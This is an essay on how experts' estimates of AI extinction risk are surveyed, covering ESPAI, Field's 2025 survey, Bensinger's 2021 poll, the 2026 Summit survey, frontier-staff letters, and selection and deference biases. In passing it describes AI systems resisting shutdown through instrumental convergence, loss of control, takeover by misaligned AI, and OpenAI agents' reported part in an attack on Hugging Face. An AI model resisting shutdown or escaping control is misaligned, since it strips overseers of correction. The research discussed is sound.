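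Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers expected it much later. In 2024, they gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098, a gap of 56 years. The gap was more than sixty years in every earlier round.

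AI Impacts assigns the two questions to different people at random, so the difference of more than half a century comes from the wording, not from individual researchers contradicting themselves.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expect all occupations to become automatable later than all tasks, but they list several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may estimate when businesses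 would actually replace their staff, despite being told to estimate when machines could do the work.

Some of these explanations cast more doubt on the forecasts than others. If respondents were thinking about adoption, they misread one question, and their view of what AI can do might still be consistent. If a few concrete examples moved their forecast decades later, they probably had no settled forecast. AI Impacts could distinguish between these two explanations by asking some respondents the question about tasks after the same list of jobs.

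The format of the question also matters. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, such as 50%, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. For all tasks, those who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so their published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight.

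AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. After pooling the 2023 forecasts for tasks and occupations, it suggests reporting a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a fairer summary of what the researchers said, but if one of the two questions misled people, including its answers makes the forecast less accurate.

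The 50% point for all tasks has also become earlier in every round, by one year, then thirteen, then five. Someone who had made full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Three revisions are not many, but they suggest that these researchers tended to expect slower progress than they later saw.

All this makes the researchers less credible on feasibility, the premise on which they have the strongest claim to expertise. They are probably no more coherent about disempowerment, which is further from their work. AI Impacts replies that the extinction questions have been much less sensitive to wording. In 2023, the medians for those questions and for an extremely bad outcome were all 5% or 10%. This is evidence of stability, but the three direct questions share most of their words, whereas "tasks" and "occupations" make people think of different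 things.

Even the small differences between the extinction questions are odd. In 2023, the median was 10% for the question about losing control of AI, but 5% for the general question about AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment. Losing control is only one of the ways that could happen, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year question also had a median of 5%, as if the deadline made no difference. That would make sense for people who expect machines to manage every task by 2047 and think the danger will come soon afterwards, but less so for people who put full automation in 2116, near the end of those hundred years.

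### Who is missing from the list

AI Impacts warns that its sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, which build the most capable systems. These companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. A researcher who stops publishing after joining one drops off the list, but may then know more about the newest systems than anyone still on it. Leaving these researchers out could move the median in either direction, because they see the most capable systems first but also have the most to lose from calling those systems dangerous.

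The AI Impacts survey is also getting old. It questioned people in December 2024 who had published in 2023, so their answers don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll by the news site Cybernews, which reached 103 researchers in early October 2026. It found that 30.4% thought it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8% thought it not at all plausible. The poll can't show whether the 10% median has changed, because "a major risk" is not the same as extinction and "very plausible" is not a probability.

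## Surveying engineers and company staff

The word "practitioners" covers two groups who do different work. Applied practitioners build products with models that others have trained. Staff of frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and decide when to release them. An engineer who adds a chatbot to an insurer's website knows no more about OpenAI's unreleased models than a philosopher does. Averaging the two groups' answers into one "industry" estimate may therefore describe neither group's views.

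### What each group sees

People who put AI to use in companies see how it fails once customers depend on it, and how much businesses trust it anyway. When Notion, Amplify and Vercel surveyed AI engineers in 2026, 90% of those using agents had agents with permission to change files or data, up from 52%. The engineers had no consensus on how to monitor or restrict these agents. Such evidence helps judge one part of Carlsmith's argument, whether faulty systems will look attractive to deploy.

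Their experience of failures is harder to apply to extinction. Many everyday failures happen because a system isn't capable enough, as when it misreads an invoice or invents a refund policy. Extinction scenarios involve systems capable enough to achieve something their makers didn't want.

Frontier staff see new models before the public does, and they see test results that their employers may never publish. A group of current and former employees wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and that broad confidentiality agreements limit what staff can say. Outsiders can't check, for example, the internal results that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, cited in September 2026. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all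 humans’*, he wrote that these results had made him more confident that AI progress could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

Still, seeing a model early helps only a little when the question is about systems that don't exist yet. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026, and some added comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that after a decade in AI the speed of progress still surprises her every few months, however often she updates her predictions. Her colleague Xerxes Dotiwalla wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. If both are right, insiders have better evidence than outsiders about current systems but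 share much of outsiders' ignorance about later ones.

### Field's comparison of three groups

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct comparison of academics, industry and safety researchers. Severin Field ran the survey during a fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, estimates that about 10% replied, and reports answers from 111. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from his fellowship programme. Those from the programme make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

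Because of this recruitment, Field's industry respondents probably include many company researchers who publish at NeurIPS and few engineers who build products and never write papers. His questionnaire also had a single category for industry, "industry engineer or researcher," so nobody can separate staff at frontier AI companies from other industry respondents.

Field based his questions on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 interviews by the researcher Vael Gates. He transcribed the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and rewrote the most common ones as nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI for them as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The table gives the mean ratings for seven of the statements, with their wording slightly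 shortened.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
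| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Readers need to know how many people were in each group to judge whether the third row shows that people in industry dismiss the risk more than academics do. Field doesn't print these counts, but readers can infer them from the groups' shares, which he gives as 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. No whole numbers of people out of 111 produce those percentages, but 57, 14, 8 and 7 out of 86 do. The safety researchers' means look like averages of seven answers, since 1.57 is 11 divided by 7 and the others also match whole numbers divided by 7. Field mentions that 87 people reached the last third of the survey, so the career question may have come near the end.

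The ratings of the third statement had a standard deviation of 1.19. With that spread, and with 57 academics and 14 people from industry, the 0.30-point gap between the two groups' means has a margin of error of about 0.70. People from industry could be anywhere from 1 point more dismissive than academics to 0.4 points less. The gap between academics and safety researchers is 1.70 points, with a margin of about 0.94, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A survey would need about 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 0.30.

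Seven safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, may not be typical of their field, but the pattern of their answers is useful for anyone writing a questionnaire. They answered much like the other respondents on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but very differently on whether people could always turn it off. They were also much more likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI. In Carlsmith's terms, the groups seem to disagree more about feasibility and keeping control than about whether AI systems would have troublesome goals.

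None of these ratings can be converted into a probability. Field's title mentions p(doom), but he reports no estimates of it. Whether respondents consider the risk overstated also depends on what they believe other people claim. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could agree that it is overstated if they think safety researchers put it at 50%. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both.

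### Whether sceptics simply haven't read the arguments

Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off, so it might resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, compared with 70% of academics. (The 21% that Field's abstract reports as having heard of the term is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Another term was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 58% of respondents had at most heard of it.

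People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, survey organisers would have reason to give sceptics' answers less weight, or to explain the arguments before asking for estimates.

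The evidence that learning about AI safety makes people more worried is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and are worried, so even a handful of them could produce part of that correlation. People who were already worried could also have gone on to read about safety. And 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, although far fewer knew the term for this idea, so some evidently reached the conclusion without the vocabulary.

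Field's reading experiment is a better test of cause because Field assigned the passages to respondents at random. The four passages were computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of fears about alignment, an older warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, and, for comparison, a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. When respondents rated the statements again after reading, they were slightly more concerned on average, but the shift was too small to show that the passages had any effect. Results were similar across the passages.

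That counts a little against the unfamiliarity explanation. If people were sceptical only because they hadn't heard the arguments, a clear summary by a well-known computer scientist should have made some of them less sceptical. But people can learn only so much from a passage that takes less than five minutes to read, and with about 22 people per passage, Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A stronger experiment would be to pay a few hundred engineers to spend several hours studying the best arguments from each side.

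### Polls of AI engineers

Only one poll of AI engineers appears to have asked for a probability of doom, a 2023 survey of 841 people by the investment firm Amplify Partners. According to Techopedia, 12% of respondents saw no chance of doom and fewer than 1% were certain of it. A majority answered below 50%, and most answered above 1%.

Those results put the median somewhere between 1% and 50%, a range that includes the median of every group discussed so far. Amplify also didn't define p(doom) or set a time limit, so the poll can't show whether engineers are more or less worried than the published researchers who took part in ESPAI the same year.

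It does show who answers a survey of "AI engineers". More than half of respondents worked for companies that sell software as an online service, and many had little experience with AI. Among those with at least ten years in software, 38% had worked with AI for under three years. The 2026 edition, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), had 1,048 respondents. Founders and chief technology officers were the largest group at 23%, ahead of self-described AI engineers at 19%. Founders and engineers at the same start-up may use the same tools, but a survey organiser who wants the engineers' view should report the two groups separately.

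Some engineers would refuse to give a number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, objects, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that nobody has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. He adds that when journalists hear "10%" from a senior alignment researcher, they assume it is an expert estimate. This is one engineer's opinion, and nobody knows how many others share it. A poll could find out by offering "I don't think anyone can estimate this" as an answer and publishing how many respondents chose it.

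### Staff of the frontier companies

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of frontier-company staff. AI Impacts has compared company and university respondents, but it surveys only staff who publish and groups all companies together. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey went only to people working on long-term questions about AI, at OpenAI, DeepMind and other organisations. Palisade found its twelve interviewees through its own contacts. The remaining evidence is public statements from employees who chose to make them.

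The best-known figure comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that in September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". This is a much stronger claim than the similar-looking 10% median from the latest ESPAI round, because his figure covers only extinction, and only within ten years.

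He gave his estimate as a personal view, not Anthropic's. He considers the risk from today's models low, so the estimate rests mainly on what he expects of future systems. Inside knowledge may still matter, because he also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which he is in a good position to know.

Hubinger was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed, as millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Figures like these reach the public because they are alarming. An employee who puts the risk at 0.1% has less reason to announce it, and newspapers have less reason to print it. Other public warnings contain no number. The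 safety researcher Paul Christiano warned the same week of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, and readers could take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 30%.

Employers also influence who speaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while DeepSeek's do not. The Chinese government had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. An average of public statements would leave DeepSeek out, whatever its staff believe.

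Coxon claimed that people at OpenAI haven't fully taken in what advanced AI could do, while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel locked in a race. He may be right, but he is only one person, and he left both companies unhappy with them. A survey could test his claim by asking random samples of staff at each company the same question.

### The July 2026 letter

The largest public expression of opinion by staff at frontier AI companies is the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote of "a real risk" that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but did not mention extinction or give a probability. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200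 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included chief scientists and other senior executives. The letter had 1,324 signers by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

That is far more people than took part in most of the surveys described so far, but it is a small part of the companies' workforce. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three companies' combined staff. The other 96% may have disagreed, never seen the letter, disliked the request or preferred to keep quiet, so the count doesn't show how many of them agree with the letter.

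The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI fits Coxon's description of the two companies. It could also exist because the letter circulated more widely at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed it. Both companies endorsed the letter, so staff at either could sign without defying their employer.

The letter is a poor guide to how large even its signers think the risk is. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, commented that the most likely outcomes are good but that the risk of catastrophe deserves serious attention. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building systems smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt at it to be well prepared. thezvi praises the organisers for wording the letter so that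 people with such different views could all sign. He also concludes from it that many employees are "terrified". Some plainly are, but the letter's broad wording makes it impossible to tell how many.

Timing may have mattered too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face only a week before the letter came out. Unlike a letter, which collects signatures once, a survey that repeats the same question each year can show whether concern lasts after such an event.

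The people who write a letter also choose its subject. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that, in another 2026 letter, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Those signatures are evidence of the employees' views on military uses of AI, but not of their views on extinction risk.

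A survey of frontier staff should draw random samples from several companies and report engineers, safety staff and salespeople separately. An outside organisation should run it and keep the answers anonymous. Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the July list, 267 had withheld their names, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Confidentiality agreements need not prevent this, because an employee can give a probability without describing the unreleased model that influenced it. The organiser could also ask who has worked with unreleased models, and compare the estimates of those who have with the estimates of colleagues in similar jobs who have not. A large gap would suggest that inside information changes estimates, which nobody has yet shown.

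## Surveying AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers have usually spent longer thinking about extinction risk than the other groups that get surveyed. Their job includes thinking about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which only about a tenth of the published AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI had thought about a great deal. Safety researchers also wrote many of the arguments for the danger and many of the replies, so they know both.

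The usual objection to surveying AI safety researchers is that they selected themselves into the field. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander raised this objection to the 2020 survey. Its respondents had worried enough about AI to build careers on the subject, so it is unsurprising that they gave higher estimates than other researchers. They also get no feedback on extinction that could correct their initial opinions.

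### Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people. He wanted to check a claim he had made in an online argument, that most safety researchers took a certain kind of AI risk seriously. The recipients were MIRI's research team, some people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff who worked on long-term AI questions at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Forty-four (about 38%) replied, and none of them gave DeepMind as their employer.

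Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", but they named different causes:

- The *research question* blamed humanity for not doing enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- The *misalignment question* blamed AI systems for not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

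Neither question mentioned extinction. A future in which everyone survives but humanity wastes most of its potential would count, so these figures aren't directly comparable to ESPAI's. The word "drastically" was also unclear. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value, while some readers thought the word meant losing most of it.

The respondents' comments support the case for asking specialists. One respondent answered 20% to the research question and 50% to the misalignment question, explaining that much depends on how companies deploy AI, which technical research doesn't cover. Another thought that researchers might find a solution and the company building the system might ignore it. People who first encounter the subject in a questionnaire are unlikely to draw such distinctions.

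The specialists still disagreed widely. One answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. Some of the disagreement was between organisations, as the answers to the misalignment question show.

| Affiliation | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Any other named organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None given | 17 | 45% | 35% |

OpenAI's respondents (middle row) had a mean of 21%. A survey organiser could therefore raise or lower the result substantially by inviting more people from one organisation than from another.

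Bensinger had expected even more pessimism. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research question, but 11 of the 19 who fitted that description (58%) did so. Other people had predicted lower answers than he got. One reader, who kept a list of about 15 published estimates of the risk, found that the new results were roughly the fourth highest.

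The comparison with the 2020 survey was especially puzzling. Clarke and colleagues' respondents had given a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their definition included deliberate misuse, which the misalignment question left out, so their figures should have been the higher ones. Bensinger, one of the 2020 organisers and several readers suggested explanations:

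- MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, but only 1 of 43 in 2020.
- The 2020 respondents chose from a list that had fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people type any number.
- The 2020 organisers had invited people from more small groups, including some that didn't mainly work on advanced AI.
- Respondents in 2021 knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high, and some had followed the argument that led to his survey.
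- "Drastically less than it could have been" may sound more likely than "existential catastrophe", though the organisers meant roughly the same by both.

The reader with the list also considered whether people give lower estimates when they speak under their own names. That might explain why the survey's estimates were higher than those in public statements, but it can't explain a gap between two anonymous surveys.

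Without the five respondents known to work at MIRI, the mean for the misalignment question falls from 40% to about 35%, still well above 23%. MIRI therefore accounts for less than a third of the gap, unless many of the 17 people who named no employer also worked there. To measure the effect of the answer options, researchers would have to give the list of options to a random half of the respondents and let the rest write in their own answers.

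### The Summit survey of 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people who were about to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

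That median is two and a half times the 10% that published AI researchers gave in the latest ESPAI, even though the ESPAI question has no deadline. But the Summit organisers didn't ask specifically about AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and was mostly worried about consequences of new technology such as nuclear war. Another put extinction below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment much more likely. A third would not count a future in which humanity deliberately hands power to a successor species that shares many of its values. As with ESPAI's figures, the 25% is therefore an upper limit for extinction by AI.

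Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

Critics objected to calling these 59 people the leaders of AI safety. One said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed groups that the Summit might have under-represented, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academics in machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. Better coverage might barely change the median, because MIRI's staff would probably give higher estimates and the academics lower ones, but it would show more disagreement.

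### How selection can raise a field's estimates

A small calculation shows how much selection into the field could explain. It starts with 1,000 hypothetical graduates, most of whom think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Those who are more worried are more likely to take a job in AI safety.

| Estimate of the risk | Graduates | Share who enter safety work | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |
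| 10% | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| 50% | 50 | 16% | 8 |

The mean estimate among all the graduates is (800 × 2 + 150 × 10 + 50 × 50) ÷ 1,000, or 5.6%. Among the 18 entrants it is (4 × 2 + 6 × 10 + 8 × 50) ÷ 18, or 26%. The median rises from 2% to 10%. A survey of this new field would find a mean almost five times as high as a survey of the graduates, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything. The 982 people who did something else have a mean of 5.2%, only slightly below the mean for all the graduates.

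These results are close to the actual 2020 mean of 23% and median of 10%, but that isn't evidence for the model, because other invented figures would give different results. The results also depend on strong selection, with the most worried graduates 32 times as likely to enter as the least worried. If the three entry rates were 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the entrants' mean would be about 11% and their median would stay at 2%.

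The rival explanation is that studying the risk raises people's estimates. Suppose worry doesn't affect who enters the field, and 18 typical graduates take jobs in safety. Fourteen initially put the risk at 2%, three at 10% and one at 50%, for a mean of 6%. Over the next few years, ten of the fourteen read the arguments, run experiments and become more worried. Three of them move to 10% and seven to 50%. The field now has four people at 2%, six at 10% and eight at 50%, the same distribution as in the earlier example.

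Surveying safety researchers only once can't show which of these two histories produced their estimates. The estimates may be no better as evidence than those of the original graduates, or they may reflect years of study, though that study could still have misled the researchers.

### The comparison with philosophers of religion

One critic said that citing Bensinger's results as the opinion of AI researchers was like using philosophers of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God. The comparison is useful because philosophers of religion have been surveyed about how their beliefs changed. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) collects three earlier surveys in which 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers. In De Cruz's own survey, 61% of 139 philosophers of religion were theists.

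Adriano Mannino, whom Pearce quotes in *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, considered two explanations. Philosophers of religion might know better arguments for God's existence than their colleagues do, or believers might be more likely to choose the subject. He favoured the second explanation, partly because early figures from De Cruz's research showed more people moving towards atheism or agnosticism (11.8%) than towards theism (8.1%).

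De Cruz's later figures support his conclusion, though not all of his reasoning. Of the 85 theists in her sample, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics, and of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. The 118 people therefore started out as 86 believers and 32 nonbelievers. Theists made up 73% of the group at the start and 72% at the end, so changes of mind can't explain why the field is so religious.

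But about 34% of the nonbelievers came to believe in God, while 14% of the believers stopped believing. Slightly more people moved towards nonbelief only because far more had started as believers. The figures therefore don't show that studying the arguments favours atheism. They don't show that it favours theism either, since an atheist who decides to specialise in religion may be unusually open to belief.

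The figures also depend on people's memories of what they used to believe. De Cruz recruited respondents through a mailing list and philosophy blogs. She suspects that philosophers understate the influence of their upbringing because they like to think they follow arguments, but 44% of her respondents still named their upbringing or religious identity as a reason for specialising.

The analogy between AI safety researchers and philosophers of religion is weakest on how they came to their beliefs. Many philosophers of religion were believers as children, long before they could assess an argument for God's existence. People usually first meet the arguments for AI extinction risk as students or adults, and some who find them convincing change careers to work on AI safety. They were worried before they entered the field, but their worry may have come from studying the arguments.

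This doesn't remove the bias, because a survey of safety researchers leaves out people who studied the arguments just as carefully, weren't convinced and went to work on something else. There may be several of them for every person who was convinced and joined the field.

Safety researchers also seem less partisan than philosophers of religion, in that they are more willing to acknowledge evidence against their own views. Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, observe that believers almost never admit that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God, even though they could consistently do so while thinking that other evidence outweighs it. At the 2026 Summit, some people argued that worrying signs in current AI models had become much less serious. The attendees as a group also leaned slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on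 the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that most of the field developed around.

De Cruz doesn't think selection alone gives a philosopher a reason to abandon a belief, because believers are not worse at philosophy than anyone else. That seems right, and a safety researcher with good reasons for a 30% estimate needn't lower it on learning why colleagues joined the field. But someone reading a survey sees how many people are worried and not their reasons, and selection could have produced that number whether or not the reasons are good.

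### Data that would separate selection from learning

In the selection model, entrants' mean estimate is 26% on their first day and is the same years later, whereas in the learning model it starts at 6% and rises. An organiser could distinguish between the two models by recording each person's estimate at entry and repeating the question every year.

People may study the arguments before they apply for a job, so the first record should come earlier still. A university could ask all its computer science students for an estimate in their first year, before most of them have read anything on the subject, and then see who takes up safety work. If those who later join were already far more worried than their classmates, the difference began with selection. If they were typical students who became worried after a course or a reading group, learning accounts for much of it.

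The organiser also has to track people who leave. Suppose that four of the eight entrants who put the risk at 50% study the problem, lower their estimates to 2% and quit. The mean estimate is then about 15% among all 18 people, but 19% among the 14 who remain. A survey of current staff would miss the four who left, whose answers are among the most useful evidence of whether people stay worried after studying the problem closely.

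Training programmes offer a stronger test. Most have more applicants than places, and the last few people they accept are probably much like the first few they reject. An organiser could ask both groups for estimates when they apply and again two years later. Worry affected both groups' decision to apply, so a gap that opened later would come from the programme, though it could reflect the company of worried colleagues as well as the arguments.

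In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) did something similar for a whole profession. They surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020 and compared the answers of those who took part both times. Most views gained or lost less than two percentage points of support among these repeat respondents. They also calculated the change in comparable departments with the repeat respondents removed, which shows the effect of people arriving and leaving. Opinion on whether we can know anything independently of experience moved towards yes in the departments but towards no among the repeat respondents, a difference that two ordinary surveys would have hidden.

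Bourget and Chalmers take the small changes between surveys as a sign that philosophers don't often change their views. Small overall changes are weak evidence for this, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. A survey of safety researchers should report how many people raised their estimates, how many lowered them and by how much.

The 2020, 2021 and 2026 surveys of safety researchers each polled people only once, after they had joined the field, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% to more than 10% in about a year, but he is one person and was already working on the subject. Field's finding that people who know the safety vocabulary are more worried fits both explanations equally well.

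### Deference to colleagues

Deference can leave the field with fewer separate opinions than researchers, because a researcher who has no time to work out an estimate may borrow one from a respected colleague. Sam Clarke, who helped organise the 2020 survey, discusses this problem in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. He focuses mainly on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but suspects that discussions of p(doom) would also benefit if people said whose view they were repeating.

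In October 2022, 91 users of two internet forums answered a survey about whom they deferred to on when AGI would arrive. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a long forecast. Some of the people who named themselves may have been less independent than they thought. One user said that even when they seemed to have their own view, it was heavily influenced by knowing what Cotra and another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had said.

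It is often sensible for an individual to defer to someone else's forecast. A biosecurity specialist who adopts Cotra's may well be more accurate than one who makes up a number. But a survey organiser who counts Cotra and twenty people who borrowed from her as 21 independent opinions is making a mistake.

If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* answers is only as reliable as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. This applies even if respondents don't consciously defer to anyone, because people who read the same books and attend the same meetings can share errors. Nobody has measured *r* for safety researchers. If it were 0.2, the 59 answers from the Summit would be equivalent to fewer than five independent answers, and even thousands of answers would be equivalent to no more than five.

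The Summit led to a dispute about this. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more or much more work on the danger that a group of people will use AI to seize power. A critic pointed out that prominent members of the community had argued for this in memos that the organisers recommended to attendees. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most visible, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Recording when each person answered and what they had read by then would have settled the dispute.

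Respondents may also adjust their answers to what they think colleagues will find reasonable. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about assigning a 65% probability to outcomes that he expected many respected people to put at 10%. He gave his real estimate anyway, but others may have moved theirs towards the figure they expected from colleagues, which would have made researchers appear to agree more than they did.

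Some researchers try to limit how much deference affects the probabilities they report. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post about forecasting AGI, usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to others, so that people who defer to him aren't partly deferring to their own views. He admits that he can't fully separate his own views from other people's, because he formed his opinions by talking to many people.

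One reader of Bensinger's results proposed asking respondents for two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. He expected the second set to vary less. The first set is more useful for combining estimates, because the second already includes colleagues' views, and averaging it would count the most influential people many times. Survey organisers should also ask respondents whose judgement they rely on most. If half of them name the same two researchers, the organisers should interview those two about their reasons.

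## Surveying philosophers

In the 2021 exchange, the reader who distrusted data scientists preferred philosophers of AI, arguing that they know more and have less to gain from a wrong answer. Few organisers have followed this suggestion. Most of the evidence on philosophers' estimates comes from a 2012–13 survey in which they were a small minority of respondents, and from four philosophers who reviewed Carlsmith's report.

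### What philosophers can and can't judge

Philosophers learn to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and they seem to be good at it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, cite earlier studies in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems where the obvious answer is wrong. In another study, philosophy graduate students assessed arguments and evidence better than schoolteachers did.

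Philosophers have plenty to check in the case for AI extinction risk. Much of it relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems would seek power whatever their final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. It is easy to agree that money and computing power would help with most goals, but much harder to show that a system would keep acquiring them until people had lost control. A respondent who has never separated the two claims may accept the second because the first is obvious.

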